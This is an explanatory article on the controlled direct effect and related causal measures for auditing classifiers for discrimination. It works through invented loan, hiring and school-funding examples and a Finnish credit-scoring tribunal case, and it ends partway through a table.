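# The controlled direct effect as a measure of how much one input feature drives a classifier's predictions

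## What a controlled direct effect is and how to compute it for a classifier

The controlled direct effect (CDE) of a variable is the change in an outcome when that variable takes a new value and all the other direct causes of the outcome stay at chosen values. The idea comes from causal inference, the part of statistics that studies the effects of actions. Epidemiologists use it to ask whether a treatment works directly or through some other change it causes, and lawyers and social scientists ask much the same about the effects of sex and race on hiring. It also applies to classifiers, which are programs that take a record describing a person or thing and predict its class, usually by computing a numerical score. If a bank scores loan applicants with a classifier, the CDE of sex is the difference in an applicant's score when the entry for sex changes from "man" to "woman" and every other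 entry stays the same.

Men's and women's average scores can differ even if the classifier doesn't use sex. If the women who apply for loans earn less than the men, a classifier that depends only on income will give them lower scores on average. To measure the effect of sex, an auditor (anyone who examines the classifier, whether for a regulator, a court or the bank) therefore needs a way to change sex alone.

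### Causes, interventions, mediators and confounders

A variable X is a cause of Y if setting X to a different value would change Y. The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised the notation do(X = x) to distinguish setting X to x from observing that X equals x. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, uses the example of an educational programme, students' homework and their exam scores. If the programme is optional, motivated students are more likely to join, and they would have done more homework anyway. Comparing the homework of participants and non-participants would therefore overstate the programme's effect. The intervention do(programme = 1) corresponds to an experimenter assigning students to the programme at random, so that motivation no longer influences who takes part.

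In this example, motivation is a confounder, meaning that it influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. Other authors use the word more loosely, for any variable associated with both, and Pearl objects to this. Homework is a mediator, meaning that it lies on a causal path from the programme to the exam score. Suppose the programme adds two hours of homework a week, each hour adds three points to the exam score, and better teaching in the programme adds another four points. The direct effect is then 4 points and the effect through homework is 6. The total effect is 10 points, which is the change in the score when the programme changes and homework is free to change with it.

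The sum works out exactly because the example is linear, so an hour of homework adds three points whether or not the student is in the programme. In many systems, the effect of one variable depends on the level of another. If students needed both the programme and the homework to pass the exam, the programme would greatly help a student who did plenty of homework but not one who did none. There would then be no single direct effect, and the investigator would have to state the level of homework at which a reported effect holds.

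### Controlled, natural and total effects

The definitions in Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, deal with this case. Write Y(x, z) for the value that the outcome would take for one unit (a patient, say, or a loan application) if someone set X to x and set the other direct causes of Y, together called Z, to z. Let x₀ be the reference value of X from which the change starts. For that unit,

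CDE = Y(x, z) − Y(x₀, z).

Pearl's average controlled direct effect is the average of this difference over a population of units, with the same z for every unit. Auditors of classifiers usually also average over the values of z that occur in the population, and from here on "average CDE" means the result of both averages. Pearl also gives a yes-or-no definition, in which X has a controlled direct effect on Y for a unit if the two outcomes differ for at least one setting z and at least one pair of values of X.

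The natural direct effect (NDE) differs from the CDE in where it holds the other variables. Instead of a value z that the investigator picks, it uses the value that Z would have had for this very unit under the reference value of X. With Z(x₀) for that value,

NDE = Y(x, Z(x₀)) − Y(x₀, Z(x₀)).

The total effect lets Z respond: it is Y(x, Z(x)) − Y(x₀, Z(x₀)).

Pearl illustrates the difference between the CDE and the NDE with a single patient. A drug causes headaches, and people with headaches take aspirin, which may alter how well the drug works. This patient takes aspirin if and only if treated, and the drug works for this patient only with aspirin. We score recovery as 1 and no recovery as 0, and assume that aspirin without the drug does nothing. If the patient gets aspirin regardless of treatment, treatment changes the outcome from 0 to 1, so the CDE at "aspirin" is 1. If the patient never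 gets aspirin, the drug fails, so the CDE at "no aspirin" is 0. The NDE is also 0, because it keeps aspirin at its untreated level, which is none. The total effect is 1, because treatment causes a headache, which leads the patient to take the aspirin that makes the drug work.

Which effect to use depends on the intended action. A doctor who might tell every patient to take aspirin needs the CDE with aspirin present. A manufacturer who wants to stop the drug from causing headaches needs the NDE averaged over patients, who would still take aspirin for other reasons. Pearl also finds the NDE in a US court's test for employment discrimination.

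Robins and Greenland (1992) introduced the NDE to epidemiology as the "pure" direct effect in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*. According to *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (Robins and Richardson, 2010), Pearl kept the definition but changed "pure" to "natural". Robins and Richardson use the example of a trial in which X is smoking, Z is high blood pressure a month later and Y is a heart attack within three months. The pure direct effect is the effect smoking would have on the risk of a heart attack if something blocked its effect on blood pressure.

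Robins and Greenland showed that the usual way to estimate a direct effect, which was to adjust for the intermediate variable, can give a biased answer. An example is comparing smokers with non-smokers who have the same blood pressure. They also showed that an experiment which randomises only the exposure cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions, even if every subject spends time in both arms of the trial. If the exposure and the intermediate variable interact to cause disease, randomising both is not enough either.

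The formula for the NDE shows why the last result holds. Robins and Richardson explain that to observe the NDE in a person, an investigator would have to keep the person from smoking, record their blood pressure, return them to their state before the experiment, and then make them smoke while holding their blood pressure at the recorded value. No trial can return a person to an earlier state. The CDE does not require this step, because the investigator chooses z, and an experiment that randomises both X and Z can estimate the CDE. Pearl blames the 1992 result for researchers leaving natural effects alone for nine years, until the 2001 paper gave conditions under which ordinary data are enough to estimate them.

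Most published attempts to isolate the "effect of sex" or the "effect of race" rely on adjustment, which can bias the result. Pearl (2011) argues in *The Mediation Formula* that "holding Z fixed" has to mean setting Z by intervention, not selecting cases that share a value of Z. Suppose that smoking and an inherited condition both raise blood pressure, and that the condition also raises the risk of a heart attack. Among people with high blood pressure, non-smokers are then more likely than smokers to have the condition, so they have an extra risk of heart attack that is unrelated to not smoking. Comparing the two groups can therefore show a difference even if smoking has no direct effect. Setting everyone's blood pressure by intervention would break its link with the inherited condition and remove the false difference.

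### Why a classifier is an easy case

With a classifier, somebody can. A trained classifier is a function f that maps a row of inputs to a score, and nothing else enters the calculation. If X is the input of interest and Z is the rest of the row, then Y(x, z) is simply f(x, z), and the CDE on the prediction is

f(x, z) − f(x₀, z).

An auditor who can submit rows and see the results can compute both terms. A third variable may have influenced which values of X and Z appear together in the bank's files, but it does not confound the comparison, because it can affect the output only through the inputs, which the auditor sets. The auditor can also run the trial that Robins and Richardson describe as impossible for people, because copying a row of data restores its earlier state. All this holds for a neural network with any number of layers as well as for a table of points.

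Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish the true features of an object from the values given to the algorithm. The two normally match, but an intervention on the algorithm changes only the values it is given. For example, the applicant remains a man with a certain income, but the input row lists him as a woman. Janzing et al. point out that the only causal knowledge needed to compute the effect is that the inputs cause the output. It doesn't matter whether sex influences income in the world, or whether something else influences both.

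Janzing and colleagues' smallest example shows why the auditor should overwrite values and not sort existing rows. The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ returns its first input and ignores its second. In the data, both inputs are 0 in half the rows and 1 in the other half. If the auditor sorts the rows by x₂, the average output is 0 in one group and 1 in the other, so x₂ appears to determine the output. If the auditor instead overwrites x₂ and leaves x₁ alone, the output does not change. Janzing and colleagues were criticizing a popular method for attributing predictions to inputs. Its theoretical version averaged over sorted rows, so it could assign importance to an input that the function does not use.

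The argument holds under two practical conditions. First, the auditor must control every input to the calculation. If the bank's software looks up another item about the applicant, such as a credit bureau score, that item is also an input and must stay fixed. Second, if the system has a random component, the auditor must query it repeatedly with each copy and compare the averages. A further problem is that a classifier returns a number for any row, including combinations of features that no applicant has. Statisticians say that overlap fails for such rows. The CDE there correctly describes the function but may not be relevant to any real applicant.

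### The prediction is not the outcome

The calculations above are easy because Y is the output of a program, not whether the applicant repays the loan. The CDE of sex on a predicted probability of default therefore does not estimate the CDE of sex on actual default.

A feature's CDE on a model's prediction can differ from its effect on the real outcome. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls the CDE on the prediction a "model intervention effect" and defines it as the change in predicted probability when one feature goes from 0 to 1 and the others keep their values. In the paper's example, ice cream sales have a positive effect on a model's prediction of drownings because both rise in hot weather, but banning ice cream would not prevent drownings. Conversely, a credit model without an input for sex has a CDE of sex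 equal to zero by construction, whether or not sex affects repayment.

Cheng and colleagues ask when a feature's effect on the prediction can be read as evidence about the world. Their basic theorem states that a feature has a non-zero average effect on the prediction if and only if it is a direct cause of the real outcome, provided that four conditions hold: the independences in the data match the causal structure exactly, the model reproduces the conditional probabilities in the data precisely, no relevant variable is missing, and no input is a consequence of the outcome. They relax the third condition for missing causes that leave some trace among the inputs, though this can occasionally produce false positives. When a missing cause leaves no trace, they advise against any causal interpretation. Lending hardly ever meets these conditions, because repayment depends on things like illness,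 divorce and the generosity of relatives, many of which lenders have no record of.

An audit of whether a bank treats men and women alike is about the bank's decisions. When a classifier makes those decisions, its output is the outcome of interest, so the controlled direct effect on that output is a useful measure. It doesn't support claims about the people being classified, such as that women really are a worse risk.

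### The procedure

An auditor with a set of rows and permission to query the classifier proceeds as follows.

1. Choose the two values to compare, and which of them is the reference. For sex this may be "woman" against "man". For age it is a real choice, since 30 against 60 and 30 against 31 are different questions.
2. Choose the rows. They define the population over which the average will run.
3. Copy each row twice. In one copy set the input to the reference value, in the other to the new value, and leave everything else untouched.
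4. Run both copies through the classifier.
5. Subtract the output for the reference value from the output for the new value. The result is the CDE for that row.
6. Summarise the results: the average, the average within relevant groups, and the measures of spread described below.
7. Attach an interval. Draw as many rows as the sample holds, at random and with replacement, recompute the summary, repeat this a thousand times or more, and report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the values.

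The computation takes two queries per row, or 2n for n rows. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes a tool that audits hiring software in this way, except that it changes several inputs together. These are the protected attributes (characteristics such as sex, race and age on which the law restricts decisions) and their close proxies (inputs that carry information about them). The result is the joint effect of the whole set. Barach uses the group with the higher rate of favourable outcomes as the reference, so each shift shows how the candidate would have fared as a member of that group. An average would be a poor reference value for a variable like sex, because no candidate has a sex of 0.4 and the classifier's output for that value has no clear meaning.

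The result can depend on which rows are used. In *Fairness Testing*, Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) present Themis, a program that generates test inputs from a description of the valid ones, runs the software on pairs that differ only in one feature, such as race, and measures how often the output changes. Their basic measure covers every possible input, but they note that a bank may care only about applications like those of its customers. The two populations can give different results for the same software, so an auditor should state the population next to the number. Plotting the average output for each value the input is set to gives a partial dependence plot, which shows the same calculation as a graph.

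Step 7 accounts only for the uncertainty from sampling applicants, not for how the average might change if the bank retrained the model on new data. If the rows are all the applicants the auditor cares about, the average for this model is exact and needs no interval.

### A loan model

An invented example shows how the quantities differ. A bank scores applicants from two inputs, sex and income, and a higher score is better. Half the applicants are men and half are women.

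| Income | Score, man | Score, woman | CDE of being a woman | Share of men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 80% | 40% |
| Low | 0.45 | 0.30 | −0.15 | 20% | 60% |

With man as the reference value, the CDE of being a woman is 0 at high income and −0.15 at low income. Because the effect of sex depends on income, no single number describes this model. The average CDE weights the two values by the share of all applicants at each income level. Low-income applicants make up 40 per cent of the total (half of 20 per cent plus half of 60 per cent), so the average CDE is 0.40 × (−0.15) = −0.06. With a sample of 1,000 applicants, the interval from step 7 would run from about −0.065 to −0.055.

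The NDE from the male baseline is the average change in men's scores if the bank treated them as women and their incomes stayed the same. Only 20 per cent of men have low incomes, so the NDE is 0.20 × (−0.15) = −0.03. Pearl shows that in simple cases, where nothing confounds the effect of X on Z, the NDE is always a weighted average of CDEs of this kind, with weights from the distribution of Z under the reference value. The auditor needs no extra queries to compute it, because a man's recorded income is the income he has as a man. Averaging the row-by-row results over the men alone gives −0.03. Averaging them over the women gives −0.09, and the average CDE of −0.06 lies halfway between because the groups are equal in size.

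Some auditors mistakenly flip each row to the opposite sex and average the changes. In this model, the flip lowers the prediction by 0.03 on average for men and raises it by 0.09 for women, so the mean change is +0.03, which has the wrong sign and the wrong size. Step 3 avoids this mistake by running every row once as a man and once as a woman and always subtracting in the same direction.

The raw gap is larger than any of these averages. Men's average score is 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.57 and women's is 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.42, a difference of −0.15. It equals the CDE at low income only by coincidence. If no confounder links sex and income among the applicants, this difference is also the total effect of sex on the score. Whether such a confounder exists depends on who applies for loans and why, which can't be determined by querying the classifier.

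Subtracting the NDE from the total effect leaves −0.12, which is not due solely to women's lower incomes. If the men had the women's incomes but were still scored as men, their average would fall from 0.57 to 0.51, a drop of 0.06. The other 0.06 arises because a low income lowers a woman's score by 0.30 points in this model and a man's by only 0.15. The arithmetic does not determine whether to count that part as an effect of sex or of income, which is one reason to report the CDE at each income level before any average.

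### Score or decision

So far the outcome has been the score. Suppose now that the outcome is the bank's decision, and that the bank approves every applicant who scores 0.40 or more. It approves all high-income applicants. Among low-income applicants, it approves the men, who score 0.45, and rejects the women, who score 0.30. Changing sex alone therefore changes the decision only for low-income applicants, who are 40 per cent of all applicants. This share is the flip rate, the proportion of cases whose predicted class changes when only the protected attribute changes. The statistical parity difference is the gap between the groups' approval rates with nothing held fixed. The bank approves all the men and 40 per cent of the women, so the difference is −60 percentage points.

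Raising the threshold to 0.50 removes every flip, because low-income men now fail along with low-income women. Sex no longer changes any decision, although the scores and the CDE on the score stay the same. The classifier now approves 80 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, and this remaining gap comes entirely from the difference in incomes.

An auditor should measure whatever the institution acts on. If the bank sets interest rates from the score, or staff work through applicants in order of score, then a difference of 0.15 disadvantages people even when no threshold is nearby. If the bank uses only a yes or no, an applicant can complain about a flip in that decision. When both the score and the decision are available, it is sensible to compute both measures, because the bank can change its threshold at any time and a model with a large CDE on the score may then have a high flip rate.

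Barach's argument about which cases to flag for human review depends mainly on how far a score is from the decision threshold. An earlier version of the tool ranked decisions by the fraction of the model's attributions that came from protected inputs. On census income records, this ranking was worse than chance at identifying the decisions that flipped, with an area under the curve of 0.265, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A candidate far below the threshold may fail either way even if the score depends heavily on protected inputs, while a small shift in score can change the decision for a candidate near the threshold. Ranking by the absolute size of the shift reached 0.963, which is less impressive than it looks because the shift and the flip are computed from the same two queries. The 0.265 result is still a good reason to be cautious about using attribution shares to judge individual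 decisions.

### When effects cancel

The average CDE can be near zero even when the input has an effect. Pearl observes that if employers prefer men for high-paying jobs and women for low-paying ones, averaging over the jobs would miss the pattern. The invented shortlisting model below behaves this way.

| Post | Share of applicants | Score, man | Score, woman | CDE of being a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
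| Managerial | 25% | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| Clerical | 75% | 0.55 | 0.65 | +0.10 |

The average CDE is 0.25 × (−0.30) + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0. An auditor who reported only this average would miss that the model takes 0.30 off the score of every woman who applies to be a manager. Averaging the absolute values instead keeps positive and negative effects from canceling. The mean absolute effect is 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.15, and it can be zero only if the CDE is zero for every row.

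The flip rate measures how often changing an applicant's sex changes the decision. At a threshold of 0.50, clerical applicants pass whatever their sex, but managerial applicants pass as men and fail as women. The flip rate is 25 per cent, and every flip goes against women. At a threshold of 0.60, the decision flips for all applicants, because managerial applicants still pass only as men and clerical applicants now pass only as women. The average effect of being a woman on the chance of passing is then plus 50 percentage points. Neither the flip rate nor the mean absolute effect has a sign, so an auditor has to report the direction of the flips separately, preferably by type of post.

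Measures that compare groups have the same problem. In an example from Galhotra and colleagues, two loan applications are identical except for race, and the software approves one and rejects the other. For another such pair, it favours the other race. The two groups' approval rates are equal, so a test that compares them finds no difference. In a second example, the software approves 30 per cent of one group at random and the 30 per cent of the other group with the most savings. The rates are again equal, though the software applies a different rule to each group. Cancellation also weakens one half of the theorem by Cheng and colleagues, which says that a zero average effect implies no direct cause. In the shortlisting model, the average effect is zero even though sex directly affects every score.

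Some definitions don't use averages. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (2022) counts a protected attribute's influence as direct discrimination if it is unfair and the CDE is non-zero for at least one pair of values and one setting of the other inputs. Galhotra and colleagues likewise call software causally fair only if changing the attribute never alters the output for any input. These definitions follow Pearl's yes-or-no version, so effects in opposite directions can't cancel out. They are also very strict. A credit model whose score moves by 0.001 for a single combination of inputs, which no applicant has ever had, meets the non-zero condition just as the shortlisting model does. An auditor who finds a non-zero CDE still has to report how large it is, how many people it affects and whether it changes their outcomes.

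## School funding and salaries: direct and total effects that point in opposite directions

An input's direct effect can have the opposite sign to its total effect. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, show this with simulated data on parental income (P), school funding (F) and graduates' average starting salary (S). Income is spread evenly between 0 and 1.5, and the other two quantities follow from it:

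F = 2P³ + noise

S = F − P² + noise

Both noise terms have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the units are arbitrary. In this invented world, schools with richer parents get more funding, and funding raises salaries. At a fixed level of funding, though, higher parental income lowers salaries. Without the noise, raising income from 0.5 to 1.0 has the following effect.

| | P = 0.5 | P = 1.0 | Change |
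|---|---|---|---|
| Funding, 2P³ | 0.25 | 2.00 | +1.75 |
| Direct contribution of income, −P² | −0.25 | −1.00 | −0.75 |
| Salary, the sum of the two | 0.00 | 1.00 | +1.00 |

The direct effect is −0.75 and the total effect is +1.0. Income and funding don't interact in the salary equation, so the CDE at every level of funding, the average CDE and the NDE are all −0.75. Someone deciding whether to raise parents' incomes needs the total effect if school budgets will rise with local incomes, and the direct effect if the government keeps budgets fixed.

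### What the fitted models did

Loftus and colleagues fitted two models to predict salary from income and funding: a linear regression and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. To measure the direct effect of income on the predictions, they changed income and kept funding fixed. For the total effect, they also needed a causal model of how funding responds to income. For example, suppose a school has an income of 0.5 and funding of 0.30. The causal model's equation gives funding of 0.25 at that income, so the school's noise is +0.05. With the same noise, its funding at an income of 1.0 would be 2.05, so the fitted model scores the row (1.0, 2.05). Repeating this for every school over a range of incomes and averaging the predictions at each income produces a total dependence plot, one of several kinds of causal dependence plot that the paper defines.

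A linear regression on a very large sample from these equations would have a coefficient of about −0.68 for income and 0.80 for funding. Raising income from 0.5 to 1.0 would change the prediction by −0.34 directly and by +1.06 in total, so both effects have the correct sign. The graph of the total effect is curved even though the model is linear, because funding depends on the cube of income.

The random forest's direct dependence on income sloped upward, although the true direct effect slopes downward. The upward slope was weak, especially at incomes below 1, and the total dependence was steeper and closer to the truth. Ordinary accuracy checks did not reveal the error. Loftus and colleagues found no trend in the forest's residuals (the gaps between actual and predicted salaries) against income or funding. A trend appeared only when they changed income in the causal model, let everything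 else respond, and recomputed the residuals.

The data say little about the direct effect because income and funding are nearly redundant, with a correlation of 0.91. If funding had no noise at all, these three formulas would give identical predictions for every school in the data:

| Formula for predicted salary | CDE of income, 0.5 to 1.0 | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| F − P² | −0.75 | +1.0 |
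| F − (F/2)^(2/3) | 0 | +1.0 |
| 2P³ − P² | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Unlike the CDE, the total effect involves only combinations of income and funding that occur, so the formulas agree on it. The noise in the real simulation gives a learning algorithm a little information to distinguish the formulas, but a flexible model can easily learn a mixture of them.

The forest's CDE therefore correctly measures the feature's effect on the forest's predictions but not its effect in the simulated world, just as ice cream sales can change a model's predicted drownings without causing any drownings.

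### Individual curves and partial dependence

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve plots the model's output for one row as one input varies and the others stay at their recorded values. The difference in height between two points on the curve is that row's CDE. A partial dependence plot (PDP) is the average of the ICE curves, so the difference in height between two of its points is the average CDE over the rows.

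Suppose a model has learned the salary equation exactly. The ICE curve for a school with funding F is then F − p², where p is the income the auditor enters, and the curves for different schools are parallel. Mean funding is 1.69, so the PDP is 1.69 − p². It falls from 1.44 at an income of 0.5 to 0.69 at 1.0, and this change of −0.75 equals the CDE. The change in the PDP equals the CDE for any additive model. If the output is a function of one input plus a function of the rest, the PDP recovers the first function up to a constant, as *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) notes.

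Opposite effects can cancel in a PDP, as they did in the shortlisting model, but the ICE curves show them. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) trained a random forest on simulated data in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*. As one input increased, the simulated outcome fell if a second input was negative and rose if it was positive. The PDP for the first input was almost flat, while the ICE curves split into a rising group and a falling group.

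Loftus and colleagues prove that a PDP with its ICE curves is the same as a plot of natural direct effects. They define the plot of direct effects by two interventions, one that sets income to p, which would also change funding, and one that returns funding to its recorded value. Only income has changed in the resulting row, which is the same row that an ICE curve uses.

This seems to conflict with the loan example, where the average over all applicants was the average CDE and only the average over men was the NDE. The two accounts use "natural" differently. Loftus and colleagues keep each school's funding at its value before the intervention, whatever the school's income was. Pearl's NDE keeps it at the value it would have under one reference income. The difference disappears in the salary equation because the CDE doesn't depend on funding. To see it, add an interaction, so that the model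 computes F − P² + PF/2. The CDE of raising income from 0.5 to 1.0 is now −0.75 + 0.25F, and its average depends on whose funding goes into it:

- Over all schools, mean funding is 1.69 and the average CDE is −0.33.
- Over schools with an income of 0.5, mean funding is 0.25 and the average is −0.69. This is Pearl's NDE with 0.5 as the reference.
- Over schools with an income of 1.0, mean funding is 2.0 and the average is −0.25.

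A standard PDP uses all the rows, so it gives −0.33, not Pearl's NDE. Loftus and colleagues also define a partially controlled dependence plot, which sets funding to one chosen value in every row. The difference between two points on this plot is the CDE at that funding value.

The choice of rows can matter a good deal in a real audit. In a hiring simulation in *Model-Agnostic Auditing* (Hansen and Loftus, 2023), 63 per cent of one gender group applied for the job and 23 per cent of the other, and the gap depended on age. A PDP over the applicants therefore averages over a different mix of people than a PDP over all 2,000 job seekers. An auditor who receives only the applicants' files may never learn that the applicants differ from the job seekers as a whole.

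The theorem concerns the model's output, not the real outcome. A PDP can estimate an effect on the outcome if the model is accurate and the inputs held fixed satisfy the back-door criterion, which broadly means they account for all confounding and are not consequences of the input being varied. The PDP for funding meets this criterion because income is the only confounder of funding and salary, and the auditor holds it fixed. The PDP for income does not estimate the total effect because it holds funding fixed, and funding is a consequence of income.

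### Permutation importance and Shapley values

Auditors often receive a ranking of inputs by "importance" instead of a CDE. One such measure, permutation importance, is how much accuracy an unchanged model loses when someone shuffles one column of the data among the rows. For a model that has learned the salary equation, shuffling income raises the mean squared error by 0.90 and shuffling funding raises it by 7.40. The measure requires the true outcomes, and it has no sign, so it can't show that income lowers the prediction.

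A model can also use an input heavily without gaining any accuracy from it. Molnar and colleagues trained a model on 20 inputs that were pure noise. On new data, permutation importance showed all the inputs as irrelevant, though the model's predictions depended on them. If one of those inputs had been sex, the model would have treated men and women differently for no benefit. The CDE would have detected this, but permutation importance on new data would have missed it.

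Shapley values come from game theory and divide the gap between one prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. To compute the share of income, one reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much the expected prediction changes when income is revealed, and averages over all possible orders. Versions of the method differ in how they fill in the inputs that are still hidden:

- Marginal Shapley values draw the hidden inputs from the data without regard to the revealed ones.
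- Conditional Shapley values draw them from rows that match the revealed ones.
- Causal Shapley values let the hidden inputs respond to the revealed ones only where there is a causal link.

The table compares these measures for a model that has learned the salary equation. The Shapley rows show the change in income's share from a school with P = 0.5 and F = 0.25 to one with P = 1.0 and F = 2.0, ignoring the noise in funding.

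| Measure | Result for income |
|---|---|
| CDE | −0.75 |
| Total effect | +1.0 |
| Permutation importance | 0.90 |
| Permutation importance, shuffling only among schools with the same funding | about 0.01 |
| Marginal Shapley value, change | −0.75 |
| Conditional Shapley value, change | +0.50 |
| Causal Shapley value, change | +0.125 |

The marginal version matches the CDE because the equation is additive. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proves more generally that marginal values contain only direct effects. The conditional version splits the total effect equally between income and funding, since either one reveals the other. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object that this gives a consequence credit for its cause, because learning a school's funding changes the estimate of its parents' income even though funding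 has no effect on income. The causal version avoids this problem, but its result here is the average of the direct effect (−0.75) and the total effect (+1.0), so it is hard to interpret as either. The CDE is simpler and keeps its units if the question is only whether the output changes when one input changes alone.

### When two inputs carry the same information

The importance of income drops from 0.90 to about 0.01 in the table because funding determines income almost exactly, so shuffling income among schools with the same funding hardly changes its values. The same restriction reduces the importance of funding from 7.40 to 0.08. *Relative Feature Importance* (König, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) describes the unrestricted measure as the model's overall reliance on an input and the restricted one as the input's unique contribution given the rest.

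Retraining without an input gives a similar result. The best possible model using both income and funding has a mean squared error of 0.04. Without funding the error is 0.08, and without income it is about 0.05. Without either, it is 1.66. Someone who removed one input at a time would conclude that neither mattered much. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, say the most reliable check they know of is to remove or shuffle inputs like these together and retrain.

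The CDE can also miss redundant inputs. A bank might record an applicant's income twice, once from the application form and once from a tax return, and approve the loan if either figure is above a threshold. If both figures are above it, lowering one alone doesn't change the decision, so each has a CDE of zero, even though lowering both below the threshold leads to a rejection. Auditors who suspect that two inputs duplicate each other should change them together, as Barach's tool does with protected attributes and their proxies.

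### Rows unlike any in the data

Changing one input alone can create a row that no real case resembles. Schools with an income of 1.0 have average funding of about 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If an auditor takes a school with an income of 0.5 and funding of 0.25 and changes only its income to 1.0, its funding is almost nine standard deviations below the average for that income. The training data contains nothing like this row, so a fitted model's output there is extrapolation. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model with inputs for sex and pregnancy, where shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men.

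Hooker and Mentch also tested random forests on such rows. They generated 200 points with two strongly correlated inputs and an outcome that depended only on the first, trained a forest, and repeated this 100 times. The forest's predictions correctly depended on the first input where there were data, but depended on both inputs away from the data. A decision tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases that fall in the same box as the new row. If the row is in an empty corner, its box must extend to the nearest data, possibly along either input, so the second input appears to have an effect. This probably explains the forest's rising direct dependence in the salary example, since almost every point on its ICE curves is in an empty region. Neural networks trained on different samples instead gave increasingly different predictions as the inputs moved away from the data.

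Whether implausible rows are a problem depends on the purpose of the audit. Molnar and colleagues describe methods that change inputs independently as true to the model but not true to the data. König and colleagues argue that extrapolation reveals more of a model's mechanism, which is desirable when safety is at stake. An effect of sex on an implausible row is still evidence that a program uses sex, even if no real applicant resembles that row. However, a developer can build a model that appears unbiased on such rows. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* discusses this possibility.

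### Keeping the comparison realistic

The easiest precaution is to check overlap. For each row, the auditor looks for real cases that have the other value of the changed input and similar values of everything else. When there are too many inputs to find close matches, the auditor can train a second classifier to predict the changed input from the others. A predicted probability close to 0 or 1 means that the row has few counterparts. Checking correlations alone isn't enough, because two inputs can depend strongly on each other and still have a correlation near zero, as Molnar and colleagues show. The overlap check requires data that resemble the model's real cases, which an outside auditor may not have, and it finds the problem but doesn't fix it.

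The auditor can then drop the implausible rows, but the result no longer covers people without counterparts, who may be the ones the audit was about. In the salary example, no rows would be left, because no level of funding is plausible at incomes of both 0.5 and 1.0. Hooker and Mentch warn that keeping only the plausible part of each ICE curve and averaging those parts can be badly misleading. At an income of 0.5, the remaining schools would have funding of about 0.25 and salaries of about 0. At 1.0, they would have funding of about 2.0 and salaries of about 1.0. The plot would rise by 1.0, and a reader would mistake the effect of funding for a direct effect of income.

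Accumulated local effects plots reduce the problem by using small steps. Each step changes income slightly, for example from 0.95 to 1.05, only for schools already in that range, and averages the resulting changes in the prediction. The plot then adds up these averages. For a model that has learned the salary equation, the steps from 0.5 to 1.0 add up to the correct −0.75. But each step averages over different schools, so the sum is hard to interpret when inputs interact. The plot also can't correct a model that has learned the wrong function. For the random forest in the salary example, Loftus and colleagues found that this plot looked much like the PDP.

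Letting the dependent inputs change keeps the rows realistic, but the result is then the total effect rather than the direct effect. Loftus and colleagues trained a neural network on data from human cells to predict the level of one protein from the levels of others. The prediction fell when they raised PKA alone and rose when they also let the proteins downstream of PKA respond.

It also requires a causal model of the inputs, and that model may be wrong. On breast cancer data, an algorithm that infers causal graphs could not determine whether cell size affects cell shape or the reverse, and the total effect of cell shape on a random forest's diagnosis depended on the direction. In the salary example, the total effect of raising income from 0.5 to 1.0 would be −0.75 instead of +1.0 if income had no effect on funding and the two were correlated for some other reason.

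## A Finnish credit refusal: the legal test of changing only the protected attribute

The salary data came from a simulation, where anyone can change one variable and leave the rest alone. Courts ask whether a real decision would have been different if only the protected attribute had changed, and they usually have to infer the answer from witnesses and documents. A Finnish consumer credit case required less inference because a points system had made the decision.

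In July 2015 a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties, living in a sparsely populated rural area, tried to buy building materials online on credit. The lender, Svea Ekonomi, refused. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the company first told him that it did not have to give a reason, and then that it had based the refusal on a statistical credit score. He complained to Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year and then took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. The tribunal decided the case (216/2017) on 21 March 2018.

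The lender checked its own records, a register of payment defaults and the man's credit score, but did not ask about his income. Neither set of records showed any defaults, so the lender refused him because of his score. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024) quotes the decision at length and describes how the scoring worked. The system grouped people by gender, age, first language and place of residence, used population statistics to find the percentage of each group with bad credit records, and awarded points accordingly. Men received fewer points than women because they default more often. Finnish speakers received fewer points than Swedish speakers, who are a minority in Finland.

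The tribunal found that he would have received the credit if he had been a woman. He would also have received it if his first language had been Swedish.

### A controlled direct effect for one person

Write d for the lender's decision, with 1 for credit and 0 for refusal, and z for everything else on this man's file: his age, his language, his address and his clean payment record. The finding about sex is then

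d(woman, z) − d(man, z) = 1 − 0 = 1.

This is the CDE of sex on the decision for one applicant, at his own values of the other inputs. The finding about language has the same form, with sex among the inputs held fixed. The tribunal didn't need an average or a sample of other applicants. Its finding on residence was weaker, because it found only that the system treated him less favourably than someone in a more urban area, which is an effect on the score and not necessarily on the decision.

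Two attributes can each be decisive, or neither may be, as an example with invented points shows. Suppose the pass mark is 50, and being a woman adds 6 points, speaking Swedish adds 5 and living in a town adds 3. Applicant A resembles the man in the case. Applicant B differs from A only in age, which lowers the score by another 6 points.

| Change to the record | A's score | A's decision | B's score | B's decision |
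|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | Refuse | 40 | Refuse |
| Woman | 52 | Grant | 46 | Refuse |
| Swedish speaker | 51 | Grant | 45 | Refuse |
| Lives in a town | 49 | Refuse | 43 | Refuse |
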